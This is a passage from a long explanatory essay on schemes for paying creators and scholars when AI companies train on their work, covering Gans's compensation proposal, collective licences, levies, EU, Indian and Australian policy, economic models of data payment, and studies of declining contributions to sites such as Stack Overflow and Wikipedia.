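The economist Joshua Gans proposes letting AI companies train on whatever they want without permission, and letting creators who lose enough income as a result recover their lost profits. The Rotman School of Management, where Gans teaches, published an early account of the idea that defines the loss as a creator's profits "had the AI not existed, less their current profits". Gans developed the idea further in *Permission to Learn*, an essay of 28 October 2026, which Brinsa (2026) describes and criticises in *Involuntary Credit*.

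A travel guide writer who earns €28,000 this year but would have earned €40,000 without AI has lost €12,000. If the law compensated losses above €10,000, the AI company would owe her the full €12,000. With a threshold of €15,000, she would get nothing. Gans hasn't said what the threshold should be. He would also abolish statutory damages for training copies. Those damages made the piracy claims against Anthropic so valuable.

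Under this scheme, developers pay nothing for a work if using it didn't reduce its author's sales, and they don't have to find millions of owners in advance. Gans reasons that creators who suffer no commercial harm keep their incentive to create. Several of his own books were in the pirated Books3 collection, and he accepts that this doesn't show he lost a sale because of a model.

Brinsa, a consultant, objects that proving a loss could cost more than the loss. The travel writer would need an expert to estimate what she would have earned in a world without AI. If the expert and the lawyers charged €20,000, she would be better off dropping the claim. She might also have to show which company's chatbot had taken her readers, since people can ask any of several for advice about Lisbon.

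Gans concedes that smaller creators "may struggle to obtain what they are owed". He replies that a threshold keeps administrative costs down, and he supports licensing wherever bargaining can work. But his formal model leaves out these costs. *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) assumes that copyright holders and AI companies cannot negotiate licences, and Brinsa points out that, in the model, everyone also learns each creator's loss after the AI's release. A small claims tribunal with its own experts, paid for by AI companies, might bring practice closer to the theory.

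A more immediate risk is that only half the plan takes effect. A court can decide that training is fair use, but Congress would have to create the right to compensation. Gans filed a brief in the case that the *New York Times*, the Authors Guild and others brought against OpenAI, and OpenAI cites the brief, among others, in support of fair use. If OpenAI won and Congress did nothing, creators would lose their claims over training and get no right to compensation.

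### Royalties by influence, and bargaining over data

In theory, an AI company could score how much each work influenced an answer, for instance with the gradient methods or Shapley values, and divide part of the answer's revenue among the authors in proportion. Suppose an answer about fishing lotteries earns the company 1 cent, the company sets aside 30 percent for royalties, and the fishing article accounts for a tenth of the total influence. The article would earn 0.03 cents. It would take 10,000 such answers to earn €3, and users may not ask that many questions about fishing lotteries.

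Only this scheme would pay an author because of a particular work's influence. Authors could refuse if their works were used under licence, but not if the law already allowed the training. The main objection is that the scores aren't accurate enough to set anyone's pay, and a company may be able to lower them by training its model further. A scheme could partly answer this by paying for broad groups, such as all works on economic history, whose combined influence should be easier to estimate than that of one article. It would then need a cruder way to divide each group's money.

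A data dividend would pay everyone the same amount, on the reasoning that almost everyone's writing or behaviour online has contributed something, so nobody would have to measure individual contributions. If the €300 million from the invented levy went to the EU's roughly 450 million residents, each would get about 67 cents. This would recognise forum users, who get nothing from publishers' deals, but it would pay a person who has never posted anything as much as the historian. The money would be better spent on something everyone can use, as Open Future proposes with its share for libraries and open projects.

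People who produce data could also try to negotiate better terms themselves. The computer scientist Nick Vincent advises them to bargain collectively and to estimate what their data is worth beforehand. He thinks some AI companies would also benefit from clearer rules, because the current uncertainty puts them at legal risk. A group bargaining this way could ask for credit as well as money, or refuse a deal.

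Scholars bargaining as a group need something they can withhold. They can't withdraw articles that developers have already copied, and few would want to stop publishing. But they have some power over new material, particularly through the learned societies that own journals. A society could refuse to license its archive to a company, or to give the company's retrieval tool access to it, until the company agreed to name authors.

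### What governments have done

The European Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI on 10 March 2026. Kluwer Copyright Blog reports that Parliament urged the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for each sector and to require full transparency from AI companies. If a company failed to disclose its data, courts would presume it had infringed copyright unless it proved otherwise. Parliament also wanted the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. The blog's list of the resolution's main demands does not include a flat fee like the one Voss had suggested.

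Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so the resolution doesn't change the law by itself. The Commission has opened a targeted consultation on copyright, to which Open Future submitted its plan. The Commission wants to improve creators' pay while "making it easier" for AI companies to access protected content. Open Future thinks these aims conflict as long as developers have to license works one at a time, since stronger opt-outs make data harder to get and broader exceptions leave rightsholders unpaid.

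In December 2025, India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade released a working paper that proposed requiring AI companies to pay a share of their revenue for training. Collecting societies would pass the money to registered rightsholders, who could not stop developers from using their works. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* argues that the plan offers nothing to the wider body of shared knowledge. For example, a free encyclopedia whose volunteers never registered as rightsholders would get no payment.

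The Digital Creators Coalition (2026), which represents creative industries, says that India has not gone ahead with the plan after opposition from the US government, creators and technology companies. The coalition opposes statutory licences and has an interest in presenting this one as a failure. But India's technology industry association, Nasscom, also asked the government in February not to replace a licensing market that was still developing.

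Australia has come closest to legislating, though its government's statements keep changing. In October 2025 it ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised that artists would control how AI companies use their work and at what price. According to Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI*, the government was then considering statutory, collective and voluntary licensing.

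Two months later, an independent senator, David Pocock, published confidential consultation documents. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two options. In one, an AI company that had made deals with enough rights companies could train on any Australian material that nobody had protected. In the other, the company would sign licences with collecting societies, and those licences would also cover non-members in the same industry. Under both options, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work.

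The first option gives companies a reason to deal with a few large rightsholders and ignore everyone else. If the law required ten deals, a developer could sign them with ten large publishers and then train on the fishing article without paying anyone for it. The second option would at least create a body that owed money to non-members.

Rightsholders criticised both proposals. News/Media Alliance (2026) and other organisations wrote to Albanese that the proposals would reverse copyright's default and destroy a growing market for voluntary licences. They also opposed a reported plan to protect developers who paid into a fund from copyright claims. The Digital Creators Coalition added that a fund only for Australians would breach the country's trade agreement with the United States. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, had reportedly told the newspaper *The Australian* in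 September that the company wasn't ready to discuss training models in Australia until the copyright barriers were resolved. Dean Ormston, head of the Australian music licensing body APRA AMCOS, replied, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price".

A parliamentary committee on AI was considering the same question. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee's early advice, on 12 October, recommended a review of copyright settings and noted that overseas developers were training models on Australian work without paying for it. The committee's final report followed on 24 November. Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) reports that Recommendation 31 asks the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid by companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties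 for companies that don't comply.

The committee did not specify how the payments would work. Its recommendation concerns companies that train in Australia, but most of the copying happens elsewhere, so it seems to miss the problem the committee noted in October. A charge on sales in Australia, like the one Open Future proposes for Europe, would reach companies that train abroad. The government is still consulting and expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Shine Lawyers, an Australian firm, is investigating a possible class action against several developers, which would test whether they needed permission for past training.

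### Which schemes would suit scholars?

Scholars with a university salary mostly want credit for their ideas. The proposed schemes differ more in how they provide that credit than one would guess from the amounts they pay.

| Scheme | Who pays, and on what base | Who receives | Can an author refuse? | Could it require credit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary collective licence | Developers, a fee for the collection | Members | Yes, by not joining | Yes, as a term of the licence |
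| Extended collective licence | Developers, a fee for the field | Members and non-members | Usually, by opting out | Yes, as a term of the licence |
| Open Future's levy | Sellers of model access, a share of EU revenue | Rightsholders, authors, performers, libraries and open projects | Only by restricting access | Only if the law added a duty |
| Learnright | Developers, a market price | Owners of registered works | Yes, if they own the right | Yes, as a term of the licence |
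| Gans's compensation | AI companies, lost profits above a threshold | Creators who prove a loss | No | Only if the law added a duty |
| Royalties by influence | AI companies, a share of each answer's revenue | Owners of works with high scores | Depends on the licence | Yes, because each score belongs to a work |
| Data dividend | AI companies, a share of revenue | Everyone, equally | Depends on the law | No |
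| Collective bargaining | AI companies, whatever they agree | The group's members | Yes, while they can withhold something | Yes |

Gans's plan suits scholars worst. The historian earned nothing from the fishing article, so there are no lost profits to recover, however many people learn the insurance explanation from a chatbot. An uncited scholar loses recognition, which the plan doesn't count.

Royalties by influence would suit scholarly authors best if the influence scores were reliable, because a system that could identify the right author to pay could also name that author. Until then, a learnright or a collective licence would serve them better. Whoever controls permission can demand a public list of the works used in training, and author names whenever a retrieval tool draws on an article. Creative Commons wants to give libraries and archives similar leverage through CC signals. For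 most journal articles, though, the publisher would control permission, and it might prefer a higher fee to having the author credited.

A levy weakens that leverage, because a company that already has legal permission doesn't need to offer anything else in return. But it is clearly better for open-access authors, who are mostly left out of licence deals. Under CC BY they waive royalties wherever the law allows, but Open Future's payment could not be waived, so they would presumably receive it. The share for libraries could also help if it paid for catalogues that let search tools find the fishing article and its author.

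Lawmakers could also use the levy to encourage companies to credit authors. Suppose the EU lowered the rate from 3 percent to 2.5 percent for companies that published a searchable list of their training works and named authors in answers based on retrieval. If every company qualified, the fund would collect €250 million instead of €300 million, and the payment per work would fall from €4.20 to €3.50. With half of that reserved for authors, the historian would receive 35 cents less a year but would be named whenever a chatbot retrieved the article for an answer.

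## What would paying for training data do to creators and AI developers?

Paying authors would add a cost that most AI developers have so far avoided. It could also change what they charge, which works they use and how much people write. Economists have mostly studied these effects with simplified models, but several studies measure how much people have contributed to websites since chatbots spread.

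### What the text would have cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, calculated what it would cost to hire people to write a training set from scratch. They assumed that writers produce 30 words a minute and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated that the text would cost roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much as training. Their training costs covered hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The ratio was 300 for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3, which is known for its low training cost, was an outlier at 6,000.

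The estimate is deliberately low because it assumes a writing speed of 30 words a minute, which leaves no time to think. At that speed, a 5,000-word academic paper takes 2.8 hours and costs $11. The fishing article, at about 7,500 words, would come to $16, which would not cover the historian's archival research. The 15th edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost $32 million to produce, not counting printing, or about 400 times this method's estimate.

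The cost of the text rises in proportion to the wage, while the ratio falls as training budgets grow. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text for GPT-6 Astra. The table applies the same method to 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words if four tokens make three words. Its lowest and highest wages are the ends of the range Kandpal and Raffel quote for data-labelling work.

| Hourly wage | Cost of the text | Compared with a $100 million training run | With a $1 billion run | With a $10 billion run |
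|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $4.2 billion | 42 times | 4.2 times | 0.4 times |
| $3.85 | $16 billion | 160 times | 16 times | 1.6 times |
| $15 | $62.5 billion | 625 times | 63 times | 6.3 times |
| $50 | $208 billion | 2,083 times | 208 times | 21 times |

No developer would pay these sums. The method measures labour, not how useful the text is, and a developer paying by the word would buy less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite research finding that a model loses little quality if it trains on the same text four times. A developer could therefore buy 2.5 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, which would cut the bill from $16 billion to $4 billion. It could also reuse the text for later models, so comparing the whole bill with a single training run overstates the burden.

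Even so, at $3.85 an hour, the text would have cost more than 10 percent of annual revenue for eight of the ten developers that Kandpal and Raffel examined, and more than the entire revenue of three. If developers had to pay such sums in advance, it could be that only the richest companies would train models. Kandpal and Raffel therefore suggest studying royalties, which a developer pays only as its model earns money.

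### How payment can cost a creator her customers

Royalties may also change the prices a company sets. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, model a platform like Shutterstock, which sells creators' pictures alongside pictures from an AI trained on them. Suppose the creators are two photographers, one better than the other. Customers' tastes lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker photographer's style at 0 and the stronger one's at 1. A customer at point x chooses whichever of these is largest, or buys nothing if all are negative:

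- from the weaker photographer: q_L − P − x
- from the stronger photographer: q_H − P − (1 − x)
- from the AI: q_AI − P_AI

Here q is quality, P is the platform's single price for both photographers' pictures, and P_AI is its price for an AI picture. The AI matches every taste exactly, so nothing is subtracted for distance. Its quality is a base level plus the average quality of the photographers it was trained on.

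Each photographer has a fixed cost of staying on the platform and keeps a share of the revenue from her own pictures. If she leaves, the platform can no longer sell her pictures or train on them. Luo and colleagues compare two rules. Under the first, photographers who want to sell on the platform must let it train on their work for free. Under the second, they may refuse, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally.

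The table shows an example from the paper, converted to dollars and scaled to 1,000 customers. The photographers' share is 30 percent. A picture that perfectly fits a customer's taste is worth $7 to that customer if the stronger photographer made it and $4 if the weaker one did. An AI picture is worth $5.50 to every customer. Staying on the platform costs the weaker photographer $52 and the stronger one $90.

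| | Before AI | AI without payment | AI with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a photographer's picture | $2.75 | $3.51 | $6.25 |
| Price of an AI picture | – | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| Weaker photographer's customers | 125 | 49 | 0 |
| Stronger photographer's customers | 425 | 349 | 75 |
| AI customers | – | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker photographer's income after costs | $52 | $0 | $712 |
| Stronger photographer's income after costs | $260 | $277 | $814 |
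| Platform's profit | $1,059 | $4,289 | $3,889 |
| Customers' gain (value minus price) | $981 | $621 | $28 |
| Total | $2,352 | $5,187 | $5,443 |

If the platform doesn't pay photographers for training data, it keeps all the money from AI pictures and wants to sell more of them. But the weaker photographer needs $52 from her own sales to cover her costs, and the AI gets worse if she leaves. The platform therefore holds the price of photographers' pictures at $3.51, which brings her 49 customers and just enough money to stay.

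When photographers are paid for training data, AI pictures bring in $5,088, and each photographer gets $763 of that. The weaker photographer will now stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform no longer has to protect her sales and raises the price of photographers' pictures to $6.25. Nobody buys hers, because no customer values them at more than $4. She earns more than before, all of it from supplying training data.

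The total rises because many customers swap a picture that suited them poorly for one that suits them exactly. Those customers gain nothing from the swap, because the AI price equals the picture's full value to them. The platform loses $400 in this example, so it would pay only if the law required it. If the photographers' costs were twice as high, the platform would choose to pay, because keeping the photographers through sales would then cost more than sharing the AI revenue.

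The weakest assumption is that the platform loses a photographer's training data when she leaves. Luo and colleagues say this fits licences that expire and platforms that need a flow of new pictures. A platform with permanent rights to old pictures would have less reason to protect her sales. The assumption of a single price also matters, because a platform that priced each photographer separately could keep the weaker photographer's pictures cheap while raising the price of the other's.

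The result doesn't carry over well to general models trained on the open web. OpenAI doesn't set book prices, and its models would hardly change if one author withdrew. It therefore has no reason to protect authors' sales even when it pays them nothing, so payment can't remove that protection. The economic model better fits a publisher that sells both its journals and an AI tool trained on them. The finding that payment for data can raise an author's income without bringing back readers probably applies more widely.

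Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, finds a better outcome for a platform where the creators themselves use AI. AI posts take no effort to make, and they cluster in some subjects and leave too few posts on others, so users engage less. If the platform shares some of its revenue with creators of valuable posts, more of them create without AI, and the platform's profit rises. The model assumes that people who use AI make no real effort to adapt its output, which is doubtful. It also leaves out platforms that sell AI content in competition with their creators, the conflict that drives the result for the photographers.

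### Paying for new work or for old

Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, a study for the European Parliament, models the AI market as a whole. Its central distinction is between works that already exist and works people have yet to make. The value of AI to users is

A = σ^γ × D × μ^m

where D is the stock of existing works, σ is the share of them that developers may use, and μ is how far new works replace those going out of date, up to a maximum of 1. The exponents γ and m determine how much gaps and staleness matter. Peukert sets γ at 2.88, so losing access to a tenth of all works would lower the value of AI by about 26 percent.

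| Rule | Total gain per year | Creators' income after costs |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence | $98.8 billion | $3 million |
| Licensing market, where creators opt in | $84.6 billion | $32.2 billion |
| Free use | $79.8 billion | No royalties |
| Free use unless creators opt out | $73.9 billion | No royalties |

The statutory licence ranks first because it lets developers use every work and sets a royalty just high enough to return the production of new works to its earlier level. Creators receive about $2.2 billion under this licence but spend nearly all of it making those new works, so they would be far better off in a licensing market. An opt-out ranks last because it removes works without paying for new ones. Users bear most of the cost of royalties through higher prices, rather than AI companies.

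Peukert warns that these figures illustrate the model and are not policy advice. The weakest input is the cost of a new work, $1.64 in 2025 prices, which comes from an estimate for songs and is far below Kandpal and Raffel's $11 for a short academic paper. If new works cost more, the royalty would have to rise and the licence would lose some of its advantage. Peukert also assumes almost perfect competition between AI companies, and infers creators' reluctance to opt in from an image dataset that only 7 in 10,000 rightsholders had joined, though nobody had offered them money.

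Peukert wants the money to encourage future works, since paying for an existing work comes too late to influence whether it gets written. By this reasoning, the historian has no claim to payment for a roughly thirty-year-old article. But this argument is about incentives and doesn't settle what the historian deserves.

Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, doubt that strong property rights would give creators enough incentive, even if negotiating cost nothing. In their model, one AI developer buys works from many creators, and each work is an imperfect guide to the best answer. Because the works overlap, each one gives the developer some of the information in the others, so the developer pays each creator less. The AI's output in the model reaches exactly half the ideal quality.

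Farboodi and colleagues attribute this result to both the overlap and the developer's power as the only buyer, but the second can produce it alone. Suppose each unit of quality is worth $10 to the developer, and producing k units costs a creator k²/2 dollars. Ideally, the creator would produce 10 units, because the last one costs about as much as it is worth. But at a price of p dollars per unit, the creator produces only p units, and the developer's profit of (10 − p) × p is highest when the price is $5. The developer then gets 5 units, half the ideal, even though nobody's work overlaps. Competition between several developers would push the price up, so the assumption of a single buyer is the one that most needs defending.

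In the model, creators also cannot sell to readers, so under free use they earn nothing and produce nothing. Scholars and Wikipedia editors do not behave this way.

Its finding about originality is more interesting for scholars. Highly original creators put in almost half less effort than would be ideal, while those who follow the crowd fall only slightly short, because extra effort from them was never worth much. Farboodi and colleagues propose an organisation that would bargain for all creators and use part of the fees for common material to pay a bonus for original work. The historian might qualify for the bonus if the organisation could recognise an original idea in an article hardly anyone has read. Farboodi and colleagues also predict that AI would eventually decline as original creators gave up, but they have not yet proved this.

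### Do people still contribute?

Websites gain and lose users for many reasons, so researchers estimate a chatbot's effect by comparing affected sites with similar sites that it should affect less. If questions fall by 30 percent on one site and by 5 percent on a similar site whose users can't easily reach a chatbot, the chatbot probably accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if questions on the two sites would have followed the same trend without the chatbot.

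The best-known estimate is that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs made this estimate by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese sites, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. According to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the largest falls were in posts about the most widely used programming languages. Another study found that the decline was concentrated among newer users.

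The questions still posted on Stack Overflow are harder on average. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) used an AI model to sort the site's questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 percent of the total before generative AI to 6.7 percent three years later, while advanced ones rose from about 13 to 58 percent. These are shares, so the number of advanced questions may not have risen. Beginners probably take their questions to a chatbot, where nobody else can read the answers.

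Reddit seems to have held up better, at least at first. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared communities whose questions a chatbot could answer with control communities. In the first six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the communities with answerable questions rose by an estimated 5 percent relative to the controls, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. An earlier study had found an 8.3 percent fall in Reddit's advice communities, so the result depends partly on which communities researchers choose. The largest changes also came after those six months.

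On Wikipedia, changes in reading are clearer than changes in editing. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) found that articles resembling what ChatGPT would write on the same subject lost views relative to other articles, but its evidence of fewer edits was inconclusive. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) found a slight fall in views of some scientific subjects in late 2024 but did not establish that AI caused it. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes the effects on editing as muted. Chatbots may help some newcomers start editing, although *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) cites evidence that they also raise the standard expected of contributions.

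The evidence on photographs is the most relevant to payment, because some of it concerns people who learned that a company was training AI on their work. Peukert describes a study of Unsplash, a site where photographers share pictures for free. After Unsplash released pictures for commercial AI use, photographers whose work was included reduced their uploads by about 20 percent compared with photographers whose work was left out. A second study found a 21 percent fall on a platform that trained on its users' work, while a comparison platform stayed stable. These studies don't show why the photographers did this. The Unsplash photographers weren't selling their pictures there, so lost sales on the site can't explain their response. They may have objected to the use itself, and it isn't clear that a small payment would have changed their minds.

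For news sites, the results conflict with what publishers report. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that several large American outlets had lost half or more of their visits from search over three years. But Google introduced its AI summaries only in 2024, so they can't explain the whole decline. An early study that Peukert cites compared American traffic after the summaries appeared with traffic in the EU, which didn't have them yet, and found that total visits to news outlets remained stable. Individual outlets could still have had large losses, and Peukert considers the evidence too thin for firm conclusions.

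### What differs for scholars

Money seems to encourage creative work among people who live by selling it. Peukert cites a study that found composers wrote more and better operas in Italian regions that gained copyright under Napoleon. Paying salaried scholars would do little to increase the supply of new work, because they have to publish anyway and would hardly write more articles for a royalty of a few dollars.

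Salaried scholars have more to lose from not being read. In the photographers' example, payment raised the weaker photographer's income from nothing to $712 but reduced her customers from 49 to none. A photographer might well accept that trade. But if a scholar lost 49 readers, any of them might have cited the work, and in Hamermesh's review an extra citation was associated with $8 to $105 more a year in an economist's pay. Losing one citation could therefore cost a scholar more every year than the single payment of $16 that Kandpal and Raffel's method gives for the fishing article.

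None of these studies measures whether chatbots have reduced the reading or citing of scholarly work. Researchers could compare how often scholars cite articles whose findings chatbots readily repeat with how often they cite similar articles that chatbots have little information about. But citations take years to accumulate, so a scholar whose readers switched to chatbots in 2025 might not see the effect until close to 2030.
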